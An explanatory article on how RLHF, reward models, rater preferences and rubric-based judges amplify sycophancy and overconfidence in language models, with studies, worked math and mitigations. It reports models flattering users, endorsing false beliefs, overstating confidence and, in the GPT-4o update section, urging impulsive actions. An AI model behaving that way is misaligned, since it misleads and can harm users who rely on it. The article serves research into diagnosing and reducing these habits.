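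Eggers and colleagues saw similar generosity when 14 people judged recordings of a robot arm, half of which showed clear failures. Participants gave about 1.7 times as much positive feedback as negative, and about 2.7 times as much when the robot had a cute face. With so few participants, the difference between the faces could be due to chance. Some participants encouraged the robot, and one said it "is trying his best".

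Chatbot developers usually ask raters which of two replies is better. A rater who would praise both still has to choose, so the comparison cancels out general generosity but keeps any preference for one kind of reply.

### From a slight lean to a strong habit

Even a slight bias in the ratings can have a large effect after training. Suppose a user states a false belief, and one reply agrees with it while the other corrects it.

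1. Raters compare the two replies and choose the agreeing one 55% of the time.
2. Developers fit a reward model, which gives each reply a score $r$, so that differences between scores predict the raters' choices. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the probability that raters prefer reply $y$ to reply $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

   A 55% preference corresponds to a difference in score of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

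3. Developers train the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from where it started. The ideal solution to that problem is

$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

   where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the reply's probability before this training and $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

The third step multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{0.20\beta}$. If the model agreed with the false belief 30% of the time beforehand, the results are:

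| Strength of optimization (β) | Agreement after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 96% |

A model that started at 50% and trained with β = 1 would end at 55%, matching the raters. Stronger optimization would push it above 55%. In this example, the direction of the habit comes from the raters, but how far the model exaggerates it depends on the strength of the optimization.

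### The condition for more agreement

Real replies don't all earn one of two scores, so the general case is more complicated. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove when this kind of training increases agreement. Let $A$ be 1 if a reply endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. On a given prompt, the change in the rate of agreement is

$$\frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{base}}\bigl(A,\, e^{\beta r}\bigr)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\bigl[e^{\beta r}\bigr]}$$

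The denominator is always positive, so agreement rises exactly when the covariance is positive. This means the model becomes more agreeable if agreeing replies are overrepresented among the high-scoring replies it could already write. For agreement to rise on average over a set of prompts, the average of this expression has to be positive.

The same change can be written as

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\bigl[e^{\beta r}\bigr]}$$

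where $p$ is the original rate of agreement, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing and correcting replies. The product $p(1-p)$ is close to zero for a model that almost always corrects the user. With the scores above and β = 5, a model that originally agreed 1% of the time would end at 2.7%, whereas one that agreed 30% of the time would end at 54%. Training has little to amplify if the model rarely agrees with false beliefs in the first place.

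With weak optimization, only the average scores matter. Agreement rises if agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections. With strong optimization, a few very high scores can reverse the result. Suppose that every correction scores 0, nine in ten agreeing replies score −0.5, and the tenth is charming and scores 2. Agreeing replies score lower on average, so weak optimization (β = 0.1) reduces the rate of agreement from 30% to 29.5%. Strong optimization (β = 2) raises it to 71%, because the model learns to write the charming replies.

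Shapira and colleagues then trace the scores back to the raters. If the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly, agreeing replies have the higher average score whenever

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right] > 0$$

where $y_1$ is an agreeing reply, $y_0$ is a correcting one, and the average runs over such pairs. This differs from asking which kind wins more often. If raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, it wins 54% of the time overall. But $B$ is about −0.09, so weak optimization would reduce agreement. Raters who firmly reject the worst flattery can outweigh their own mild fondness for the rest.

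A dataset can represent both sides of every debate and still be biased toward agreeing with the user. Raters might favor replies that agree with the user both when the user calls climate change a hoax and when the user calls it an emergency. The reward model would then learn to score agreement highly, whatever the opinion.

Raters might favor replies that agree with the user for at least two reasons. They may find agreement kinder, or they may share the user's mistake and think the agreeing reply is correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second reason has the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, and that collecting ratings this way therefore produces more sycophantic models.

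To test how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction, researchers took factual questions to which the user had added a wrong answer or an unjustified objection. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored the replies with public reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. That is a large share for questions with known answers, although corrections scored higher on most prompts.

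The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more replies increased agreement on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and reduced it on the rest. Some of this follows almost by definition, since picking high scores favors whatever scores highly, but it is still a useful check because the scores used to sort the prompts came from a different model's replies. A version trained with reinforcement learning also agreed more often than its SFT version.

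The theory suggests subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief. In the first example, the smallest penalty that prevents an increase in agreement is 0.20, the same as the advantage raters gave to agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of this kind changes the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. The penalty would also require a reliable way to detect agreement, and it would only prevent an increase, so any agreement the model had learned from pretraining or demonstrations would remain.

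### How raters and reward models treat doubt

The same arithmetic applies to hedges. If raters slightly dislike "I'm not sure", strong optimization could produce a model that almost never writes it.

*Relying on the Unreliable* looked for a dislike of doubt in four datasets used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. One was HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparisons for training a helpful and harmless assistant. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose doubtful texts about 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than confident ones. Raters apparently disliked doubt but did not especially like certainty. One of the four datasets has "synthetic" in its name, so some of these preferences may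 not be human.

The reward model had the same bias, but much more strongly. When it scored replies to questions about capital cities, plain statements averaged 4.03, replies with confident phrases 0.82, and replies with doubtful phrases −1.86. If these are Bradley–Terry scores, the model would predict that a typical plain reply beats a typical doubtful one more than 99% of the time. The comparison with the raters isn't quite fair, because the replies about capitals differed in little except the phrase, while the texts that people compared differed in many ways.

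Raters may also have had a good reason to reject texts that expressed doubt. In the same paper's tests of nine chatbots, answers that expressed doubt were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers that expressed certainty. A rater who cared only about correctness would therefore reject more of the answers that expressed doubt, and the paper's analysis of the ratings doesn't adjust for this. A reward model trained on such choices could learn to penalize hedges even when they are justified.

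The chatbots' wording is consistent with human ratings being a source of their overconfidence. In the GPT-3 family, the base and SFT versions used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, while the version trained with RLHF used more expressions of certainty. Llama 2's base and chat versions differed in the same way.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor stated confidence when the answer stays the same. They used RewardBench, a standard test of reward models that pairs a reply it counts as good with one it counts as bad. To each reply they added a line stating confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, with a random number from 7 to 10 in one copy and from 0 to 3 in another. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, for good and bad replies alike. When the bad reply stated high confidence and the good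 one low confidence, the models scored the bad reply above the good one far more often than they had without the numbers.

Favoring high confidence makes sense when an answer is good, but the reward models also favor it when the answer is bad. It is unclear whether they learned this from people. Leng and colleagues note that the usual training data for reward models contains few requests for a confidence score, so raters probably had little chance to reward one. The models may have extended a penalty for verbal doubt to low confidence scores. They may also have treated "9" as a high mark for the answer, which would not require any human preference for confidence.

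Whatever its origin, this bias affects the models trained on it. Leng and colleagues gave a reward model extra training to favor high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, a Llama 3 model trained with the corrected reward model had an expected calibration error 6.4 points lower than one trained in the usual way, and was 2.7 points more accurate. Calibration was worse when training asked for confidence but kept the original reward model, so the reward scores caused at least part of the stated overconfidence.

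### Do raters prefer to be agreed with?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024) provides the best-known evidence that raters reward agreement. Sharma and colleagues labeled the features of replies in the HH-RLHF dataset and estimated how each one affected raters' choices. According to Shapira and colleagues, raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after adjusting for truthfulness and other qualities. Optimizing Claude 2 harder against a model of these preferences also increased some forms of sycophancy.

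In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) reexamined the question using three datasets. In HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful reply as though they had made the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, people voted on replies to their own prompts. Community Alignment contains choices from annotators in five countries, collected to study differences in values.

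A language model placed each reply on a seven-point scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly validating it. The researchers then took the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. In HH-RLHF these shares were 35.5% and 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The last column below, calculated from the others, leaves out ties.

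| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin | More agreeable reply wins when they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Raters can choose agreeing replies more often than correcting ones without liking flattery, because users are often right. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of replies, each with one reply that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. In 80 pairs the user's claim is true, and raters choose the agreeing reply 60 times. In the other 20 the claim is false, and they choose the correcting reply 15 times. Overall, they choose the agreeing reply 65 times and the correcting reply 35 times, a margin of +30 points, even though they favor the accurate reply in both groups.

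Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore labeled whether each claim was valid, false, unsupported, contested, or impossible to verify. These are some of the margins, in percentage points:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
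| False, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |

Much of the preference for agreement is for agreement with claims that deserve it. But the largest margin in the table is for false claims about morals or relationships in Chatbot Arena, where voters strongly preferred replies that agreed with the user. Annotators for Community Alignment slightly preferred replies that didn't.

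The researchers also counted inappropriate agreement directly. A reply counts if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting.

| Dataset | Only the preferred reply agrees inappropriately | Only the rejected reply does | Margin | Inappropriate reply wins when only one is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 8.8% | 6.4% | +2.3 | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | 10.9% | 8.8% | +2.0 | 55% |
| Community Alignment | 6.6% | 6.5% | +0.1 | 50% |

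Bhattacharjee and colleagues read the small margins as evidence that raters don't generally teach models to flatter. The margins are small partly because both replies had the same label in 80% to 87% of pairs, and those pairs give a reward model no information about inappropriate agreement. When the labels differed, raters in HH-RLHF chose the inappropriate reply 58% of the time, almost the same as their 59% preference for agreeable replies in general. In Chatbot Arena they chose it 55% of the time, the same preference that strong enough optimization turned into near-constant agreement in the worked example above. These averages combine very different prompts and replies, so they don't predict what a model trained on the data would do, but they do show that a two-point margin isn't necessarily harmless.

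Labelling errors may also hide part of the lean, because random mistakes push the win rates towards 50%. When the researchers repeated the grading with two other models, the margins stayed positive in all three datasets, but the graders often disagreed about which of two replies was more agreeable (Cohen's kappa was 0.29 to 0.41). On the other hand, an inappropriate reply could win because it was better written or more detailed. Sharma and colleagues tried to adjust for such differences, but the margins here don't account for them.

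Raters also penalize replies that make the opposite mistake of strongly challenging a valid claim. When only one of two replies in Chatbot Arena did this, it lost 74% of the time. This preference may encourage sycophancy even though it isn't a preference for flattery. A reward model's training data includes many replies that lost a vote because they wrongly contradicted the user, so the model may learn to give lower scores to contradiction in general.

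People may be more biased when they rate replies to their own prompts, and the two datasets with the largest margins allow a rough test of this conjecture. Chatbot Arena's voters rated replies to prompts they had written, whereas HH-RLHF's workers only imagined having written the prompts. The huge margin for false moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture. But when users made false claims while sounding open to criticism, Chatbot Arena's voters preferred the less agreeable reply (−3.5 points) and HH-RLHF's workers preferred the more agreeable one (+6.7). The conjecture may hold for people who have already made up their minds, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to tell.

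The Meta study narrows the earlier account more than it refutes it. HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, still shows a lean towards inappropriate agreement. Community Alignment shows almost none, so the bias depends on who the raters are, what they rate and what developers ask them to do. This could be one reason preference training increased agreement in some model families and reduced it in others. The obvious next test would be to train models on the three datasets, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't do.

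### When a model does the rating

Developers can also have a language model score replies against a rubric, a short set of written criteria. This replaces the human rater, but people still have to choose the criteria, and criteria that sound harmless can reward agreeing with the user.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues began with about 3,600 values that earlier researchers had found in conversations with AI systems. They used a language model to find values likely to make a judge favor sycophantic replies, and selected 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote grading rubrics for these values, from instructions that didn't mention sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewards replies that "validate" the user's views and penalizes those that challenge them. The rubric for social harmony rewards replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the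 user is factually wrong".

A good teacher can support a student without any of this, by telling her which step of a proof is wrong. The rubric replaced supportiveness with behavior that is easy to recognize in a single reply, and agreement is easier to recognize than help whose benefits come later.

Some of the rubrics also penalize doubt. The rubric for respecting a user's expertise calls for information presented "confidently without hedging", and the one for responsiveness rewards answers without caveats. In training, the same instructions that teach a model to agree could also teach it to overstate its confidence.

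For each value, the researchers also used an opposite rubric that rewarded correction, accuracy or critical assessment. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B with each of the 40 rubrics, and one more with a neutral judge. The method, GRPO, has the model write eight replies to a prompt. The judge scores them, and training favors each reply according to

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{its reward} - \text{the group's average}}{\text{the group's standard deviation}}$$

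Dividing by the standard deviation of the replies' scores can magnify small preferences. If seven replies score 4 out of 5 and the most flattering one scores 5, its advantage is about 2.6. That advantage would be the same if the other seven had scored 1, so a judge with a mild preference for flattery can push the model as hard as one with a strong preference.

After 1,000 training steps, the researchers tested the models on about 3,300 messages designed to tempt an assistant into undeserved agreement. Models trained with rubrics that promoted a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained with the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for the model trained with the neutral judge. For all 20 values, the rubric that promoted the value produced more inappropriate agreement than its opposite, and the difference was largest for supportiveness (6 points).

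These effects are modest, given that the researchers chose the values for their likelihood of causing trouble. About a third of the difference came from the opposite rubrics lowering agreement, and the value rubrics raised agreement only 2 points above the neutral result. But the difference grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, when training ended, so longer training might have increased it further.

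When the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, the effects went in both directions. Rubrics for "self-expression" increased inappropriate agreement, while those for "realistic expectations" and "clinical precision" reduced it. The effect depends on which qualities the rubric rewards, and an automated judge is not inherently more sycophantic than a human one. The experiment used one small model, so it shows that the mechanism can work but gives little evidence of how much it contributes to sycophancy in commercial assistants.

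Any influence from human writing here is indirect. People value supportiveness, a language model trained on their writing turned that value into rubrics, and a second model applied them. The link between support and agreement could have come from human text or from the training that made the first model an assistant. Comparing the first model's rubrics with ones people wrote for the same values would help show which.

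### The thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o

The best-documented case of sycophancy in a commercial product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and withdrew after complaints. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (as reposted by lennxa), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

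OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* lists several changes in the update that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI said this signal was often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025).

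If the primary signal had been limiting sycophancy, giving it less weight could increase sycophancy even if users' tastes hadn't changed. Suppose a flattering reply loses 0.3 points on the primary signal and gains 0.5 on the thumbs score. If the primary signal counts for 90% of the total, the reply loses 0.22 points overall. If it counts for 60%, the reply gains 0.02, and training begins to favor flattery. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.

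Users who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down also see only one reply, so they can't compare a pleasant but wrong answer with a correct one, as they might in a paired comparison. The person rating the reply also wrote the prompt, which is the situation that Shapira and colleagues expect to be worst. Only people who choose to leave a rating are counted, so the ratings have the same kind of selection bias as online reviews. A user can also approve of a reply that praises a business plan long before the plan fails. OpenAI said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

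The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users and judged it partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If a model has learned to earn more thumbs-up by flattering people, a test that counts thumbs-up will make the flattery look like an improvement. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report from DeepLearning.AI, some expert testers felt the model was slightly "off", but the company released it because the user tests had gone well.

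OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It didn't report training the same model with and without the thumbs signal, so it remains unknown how much users' ratings contributed to the problem.

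## Changing the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning a model twice on different data takes much less compute than pretraining it twice, so fine-tuning is the easiest stage at which to test whether changing the data changes a model's habits. Several research groups have built fine-tuning data meant to make models less agreeable, less vague or more open about doubt. If such data works, it shows that training can weaken a habit, but not where the habit came from. Examples that discourage agreement might work equally well whether the model learned to agree from web text, from raters or from another model.

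### Opinions that carry no information

The earliest well-known attempt came from Google DeepMind. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, tried to teach models that a user's opinion is no evidence of whether a claim is true. They built and used the training data in four steps:

1. They took labelled examples from 17 public datasets and turned them into true or false claims. If a dataset labels "this movie is great" as positive, then "'This movie is great' is positive sentiment" is a true claim, and adding "not" makes it false.
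2. They put an invented user in front of each claim, such as a 69-year-old Stanford professor of linguistics, who either agreed or disagreed with it.
3. They asked the model about each claim without the user's opinion, and dropped the claims it got wrong.
4. They fine-tuned the model to give the correct answer, mixing five parts of this data with one part of its original instruction data.

The third step matters because the model is trained on next-token loss. If it knows whether a claim is true, it can predict the correct answer without using the invented user's opinion. If it doesn't know, and the invented users are right half the time, the loss is lowest when it agrees with them half the time, so it would learn to guess. The 62-billion-parameter version of Flan-PaLM, Google's instruction-tuned model, got nearly everything right after training with this step but behaved erratically without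 it.

In the test, a user claiming to be a mathematics professor endorsed 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before the training, models of every size tended to agree with the user, although all but the smallest rejected nearly all of the sums when no one endorsed them. Afterwards, the larger models rejected nearly all of them with or without the endorsement, even though the new data contained no arithmetic. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, got worse and agreed with every false sum. Wei and colleagues suspect that it had passed the third step by lucky guesses.

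The training had less effect on questions with no correct answer, such as political ones. Agreement with the user fell by between 4.7% and 10.0%, depending on the model. In the smallest model, the original instruction tuning had raised agreement by 26.0%, and the new data lowered it by 8.8%. The training took fairly little compute, ranging from 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model to six hours on 512 chips for the largest.

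### The same idea on a newer model

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used Wei's approach as a baseline for their own method. They wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions, used 800 to train SmolLM3-3B and kept 100 for the final test. Their sycophancy score is the share of questions on which the model changes its answer when a user's opinion comes before the question.

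They compared four methods. Synthetic data is Wei's approach applied to the new questions. Pinpoint tuning uses the same labels but adjusts only the 32 attention heads most responsible for the answers. SMART trains the model on lines of reasoning found by a search. The fourth method, their own, rewards answers using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that doesn't require the correct answer.

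| Method | Sycophancy score | Accuracy with the opinion present | Same accuracy under a second prompt | Training compute (10¹⁷ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 24% → 1% | +22 points | +22 points | 0.11 |
| Pinpoint tuning | 24% → 3% | +19 points | −12 points | 0.11 |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | 23% → 4% | +13 points | +20 points | 9.37 |
| SMART | 23% → 17% | 0 points | +14 points | 1.10, without the search |

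The Bayesian Truth Serum favours answers that are more common than predicted. The model answers each question 64 times, each time also predicting how people will answer. If 60% of its answers are "false" but it predicted 45% every time, "false" scores ln(0.60/0.45) ≈ 0.29 and "true" scores ln(0.40/0.55) ≈ −0.32. A second score rewards accurate predictions. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, under idealized assumptions and with large enough groups, answers that follow the user earn less reward on average than honest ones. But if the model's own belief is wrong, the reward will preserve the error.

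The 2023 method did best on this test and used about an eightieth of the compute. The Bayesian Truth Serum makes sense mainly where nobody has labelled answers. It also worked less reliably on other models, and hardly changed the sycophancy of Llama, Qwen and Gemma on these questions. But each result comes from one training run and 100 questions, so the top three methods differ by only a few answers.

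### Does it carry over to conversation?

In this comparison, the training and test questions came from the same collection and were preceded by the same kind of opinion. Wei and colleagues did test on new kinds of question, but always with a choice between agreeing and disagreeing. A model could learn to ignore an opinion in that format and still defer to a user who argues in her own words. Such learning can be narrow, as with pinpoint tuning, whose gain became a loss when the prompt also asked for a prediction.

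Mytsyk and colleagues also tested their method on a harder case, five-turn dialogues in which a user keeps pushing back, and SmolLM3 held its position for 0.79 more turns on average. But the model had to choose between two fixed answers at every turn, and the researchers left synthetic data out of this test because some of the competing methods don't handle dialogues.

Neither study measured praise or validation. Agreement and praise correspond to separate patterns in a model's activity, so data that teaches a model to reject false sums may not make it less likely to call a weak poem brilliant. Running SyPr, the measure of excess praise, and the ELEPHANT advice benchmark before and after training on Wei's data would test this directly. Until someone does that, the large gains are evidence only about factual questions with fixed answers.

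### Copying the answer to the neutral question

Wei's data needs a correct answer for every claim. Consistency training uses the model's own answer to a neutral version of the question. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested a version that Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier. The model first answers a plain question, such as "What is 2 + 2?" with two options. The researchers then add a leading remark ("I like answer A, but what do you think?") and fine-tune the model to give the same response as before. If $x$ is the plain question, $x'$ the leading one and $y$ the model's original response to $x$, the training minimizes

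$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x')$$

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on answers the model wrote itself. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes a similar approach that pairs leading prompts with unsycophantic answers written by Gemini instead.

Irpan and colleagues also trained the model's activations directly, so that those at the end of the leading prompt would match its original activations on the plain one. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on answers from GPT-3.5, a much older model. Each cell below gives two percentages. The first is how often the model avoids a wrong answer that the user suggests. The second is its accuracy on MMLU, the test covering 57 subjects, without any suggestion.

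| Model | Before | Own answers | Own activations | GPT-3.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.8 / 52.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 70.3 / 77.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 64.0 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 73.0 / 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 81.4 / 66.4 |

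Training each Gemma model on its own answers made it avoid the suggested answer about 10 to 13 percentage points more often, with no loss of accuracy. Gemini, which already avoided it much more often, gained only 3 points. A model that ignored the suggestion would still sometimes pick the same wrong answer by mistake. Gemma 2 2B gets 39% of the questions wrong, so if its mistakes were spread evenly across the three wrong options, it would pick the suggested one 13% of the time and avoid it 87% of the time. After consistency training, it avoided the suggested answer only 62% or 64% of the time, so most of the user's influence remained.

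Training on the older model's answers hurt Gemini the most, lowering its accuracy by 24 points and making it slightly more likely to adopt the user's wrong answer. Supervised fine-tuning rewards a model for reproducing the demonstrations, including their mistakes, so a strong model trained on a weak one's answers can learn to answer like the weak one. The effect depends on the gap in ability between the two models. GPT-3.5's answers did not harm Gemma 2 27B. In a separate experiment on dangerous requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only half a point lower on MMLU when trained on its immediate predecessor's answers than when trained on its own.

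Preference training on the same material gave mixed results. Irpan and colleagues used DPO, with the model's response to the plain question as the preferred reply and its response to the leading question as the rejected one. This was the best method for the smallest Gemma, which then avoided the suggested answer 72% of the time. Gemini got worse, avoiding it 73% of the time, down from 86%.

Consistency training can only spread behaviour that the model already shows on the neutral prompt. For flattery, one might remove the words "I wrote this" from a user's message and train the model to judge her story as it would judge a stranger's. This would help if the model praises the story because she wrote it, but not if it overpraises every story. The training could also remove useful differences between responses. A beginner and a professional need different comments on the same story, and a model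 that learned to treat them identically would give less useful feedback.

### Screening examples before training

Developers can also look for the examples that teach a habit and remove them. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), who introduced the term, proposed scoring each training example by how far its reply would push the model in that direction:

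$$\text{score} = v \cdot \bigl[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\bigr]$$

Here $v$ is the persona vector, $a$ is the activation, $y$ is the reply in the training data, and $y'$ is the reply the model would write itself. The subtraction matters because a model learns little from a reply that resembles its own. Suppose one training reply measures 0.8 in the sycophancy direction and the model's own reply to the same prompt measures 0.7, while a second training reply measures 0.5 and the model's own measures 0.1. The second training reply is less flattering but scores higher (0.4 against 0.1) because it would change the model more.

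Chen and colleagues tried this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Compared with models fine-tuned on random replies, those fine-tuned on the highest-scoring replies became more sycophantic, and those fine-tuned on the lowest-scoring became less so. Some of the high-scoring conversations were romantic role-play, which didn't look like flattery to a reader or to a model judging the text.

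Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested the idea independently in *Concept Influence*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on datasets in which half the examples were harmful, such as bad medical advice or flawed arithmetic. Training on such narrow material can change a model's character more broadly, for example by making it more sycophantic. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the unwanted traits.

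They also showed mathematically that the persona-vector score roughly approximates an influence function, a slower way to estimate how each example changes a model's behaviour. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with influence functions and 142 seconds with the formula above. Leaving out the model's own reply cut this to 57 seconds. For a million examples, these times would grow to about 13 days, 39 hours and 16 hours. The faster scores often worked about as well, although Kowal and colleagues' method, which applies influence functions to the persona vector, was the best at filtering out harmful examples.

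A dataset that is half harmful is easy to screen because the harm is in particular examples. Ordinary preference data can be harder. A similar method had worked on other habits, but it barely helped when Blank and colleagues applied it to the neutral-looking pairs that taught OLMo 3 to capitulate. They also selected the pairs that should make a model most sycophantic, and these had little more effect than random pairs. The same selection did work on an older, more general preference dataset. Screening therefore seems to work better when a few examples teach the habit than when thousands each teach a little of it.

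For OLMo 3, changing who wrote the replies did more than removing examples. When the pairs came from a pool of 23 models and GPT-4.1 chose the better and worse writers, capitulation rose less than half as much as with the full dataset. It also rose less than half as much when the model was trained only on the preferred replies. Six other preference methods raised capitulation at least as much as DPO did. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels almost eliminated it, but also trained the model to prefer a much weaker model's replies, which few developers would accept.

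Screening can also remove the wrong data. A developer who deleted the Tülu 3 dataset that Yang and colleagues scored as most sycophantic would lose useful mathematics problems and perhaps remove little flattery. Developers can instead keep all the data and add the persona vector to the activations during fine-tuning, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The model then doesn't have to shift in that direction to fit the data, so it may not learn the trait.

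### Repairing preference pairs

Preference data can favour a style by accident if the better replies also tend to be longer or more technical. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, added preference pairs to break that link. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy.

The researchers first measured how much each feature on its own affects reward models' choices. A language model rewrote a reply to exaggerate one feature, for example by opening an answer about exercise with "You're absolutely right to ask". It then rewrote that version in a plain style, so that both replies in the pair were model rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The miscalibration rate is how often a reward model's choice differed from the human majority's.

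To repair the data, they took existing pairs in which neither reply had a given feature, such as jargon. They used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected reply and kept that reply labelled as rejected. In the original data, when only one reply contained jargon, annotators chose it 54% of the time. If we added 50 pairs in which the reply with jargon was rejected to 100 such original pairs, the reply with jargon would be chosen in 54 of 150 pairs, or 36%, and a reward model trained on them would be less likely to favour jargon.

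| Feature | Change in miscalibration after adding pairs |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points (40.6% → 44.4%) |
| List formatting | +4.7 points (12.6% → 17.3%) |

Overall scores on RewardBench barely changed. The method worked best for features that the reward models favored much more than people did. For sycophancy, the reward models already favored the flattering version slightly less often than people did, so training them further against flattery increased their disagreement with people.

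Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection, but whether it is depends on what the reward model is for. Matching people's taste is a sensible goal for list formatting. For flattery, people's taste may be part of the problem, and a reward model that dislikes flattery more than people do could be an improvement. We can't tell from the study's figures, because the researchers didn't train a language model with the repaired reward models to see what it would write.

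When acting as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who uses such a judge to select fine-tuning data could add flattery that human raters wouldn't have chosen.

### Teaching a model when to hedge

Whether adding hedges to the demonstrations corrects overconfidence depends on which answers get them. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and readers take a plain answer to mean 90% confidence and "I'm not sure, but it might be..." to mean 30%. The last column shows the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy within each group of answers.

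| | Plain answers right | Hedged answers right | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 60 of 100 | – | 90% | 30 points |
| Hedges at random | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 60% | 30 points |
| Hedges where the model is unsure | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 60% | 0 points |

Hedges help only when they mark the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Hedging half the answers at random brings average confidence down to the accuracy rate, so a check of the averages would show no overconfidence. But hedged and plain answers are equally likely to be right, so the reader learns nothing from a hedge. The calibration error doesn't change either, with half the answers now sounding too sure and the other half not sure enough.

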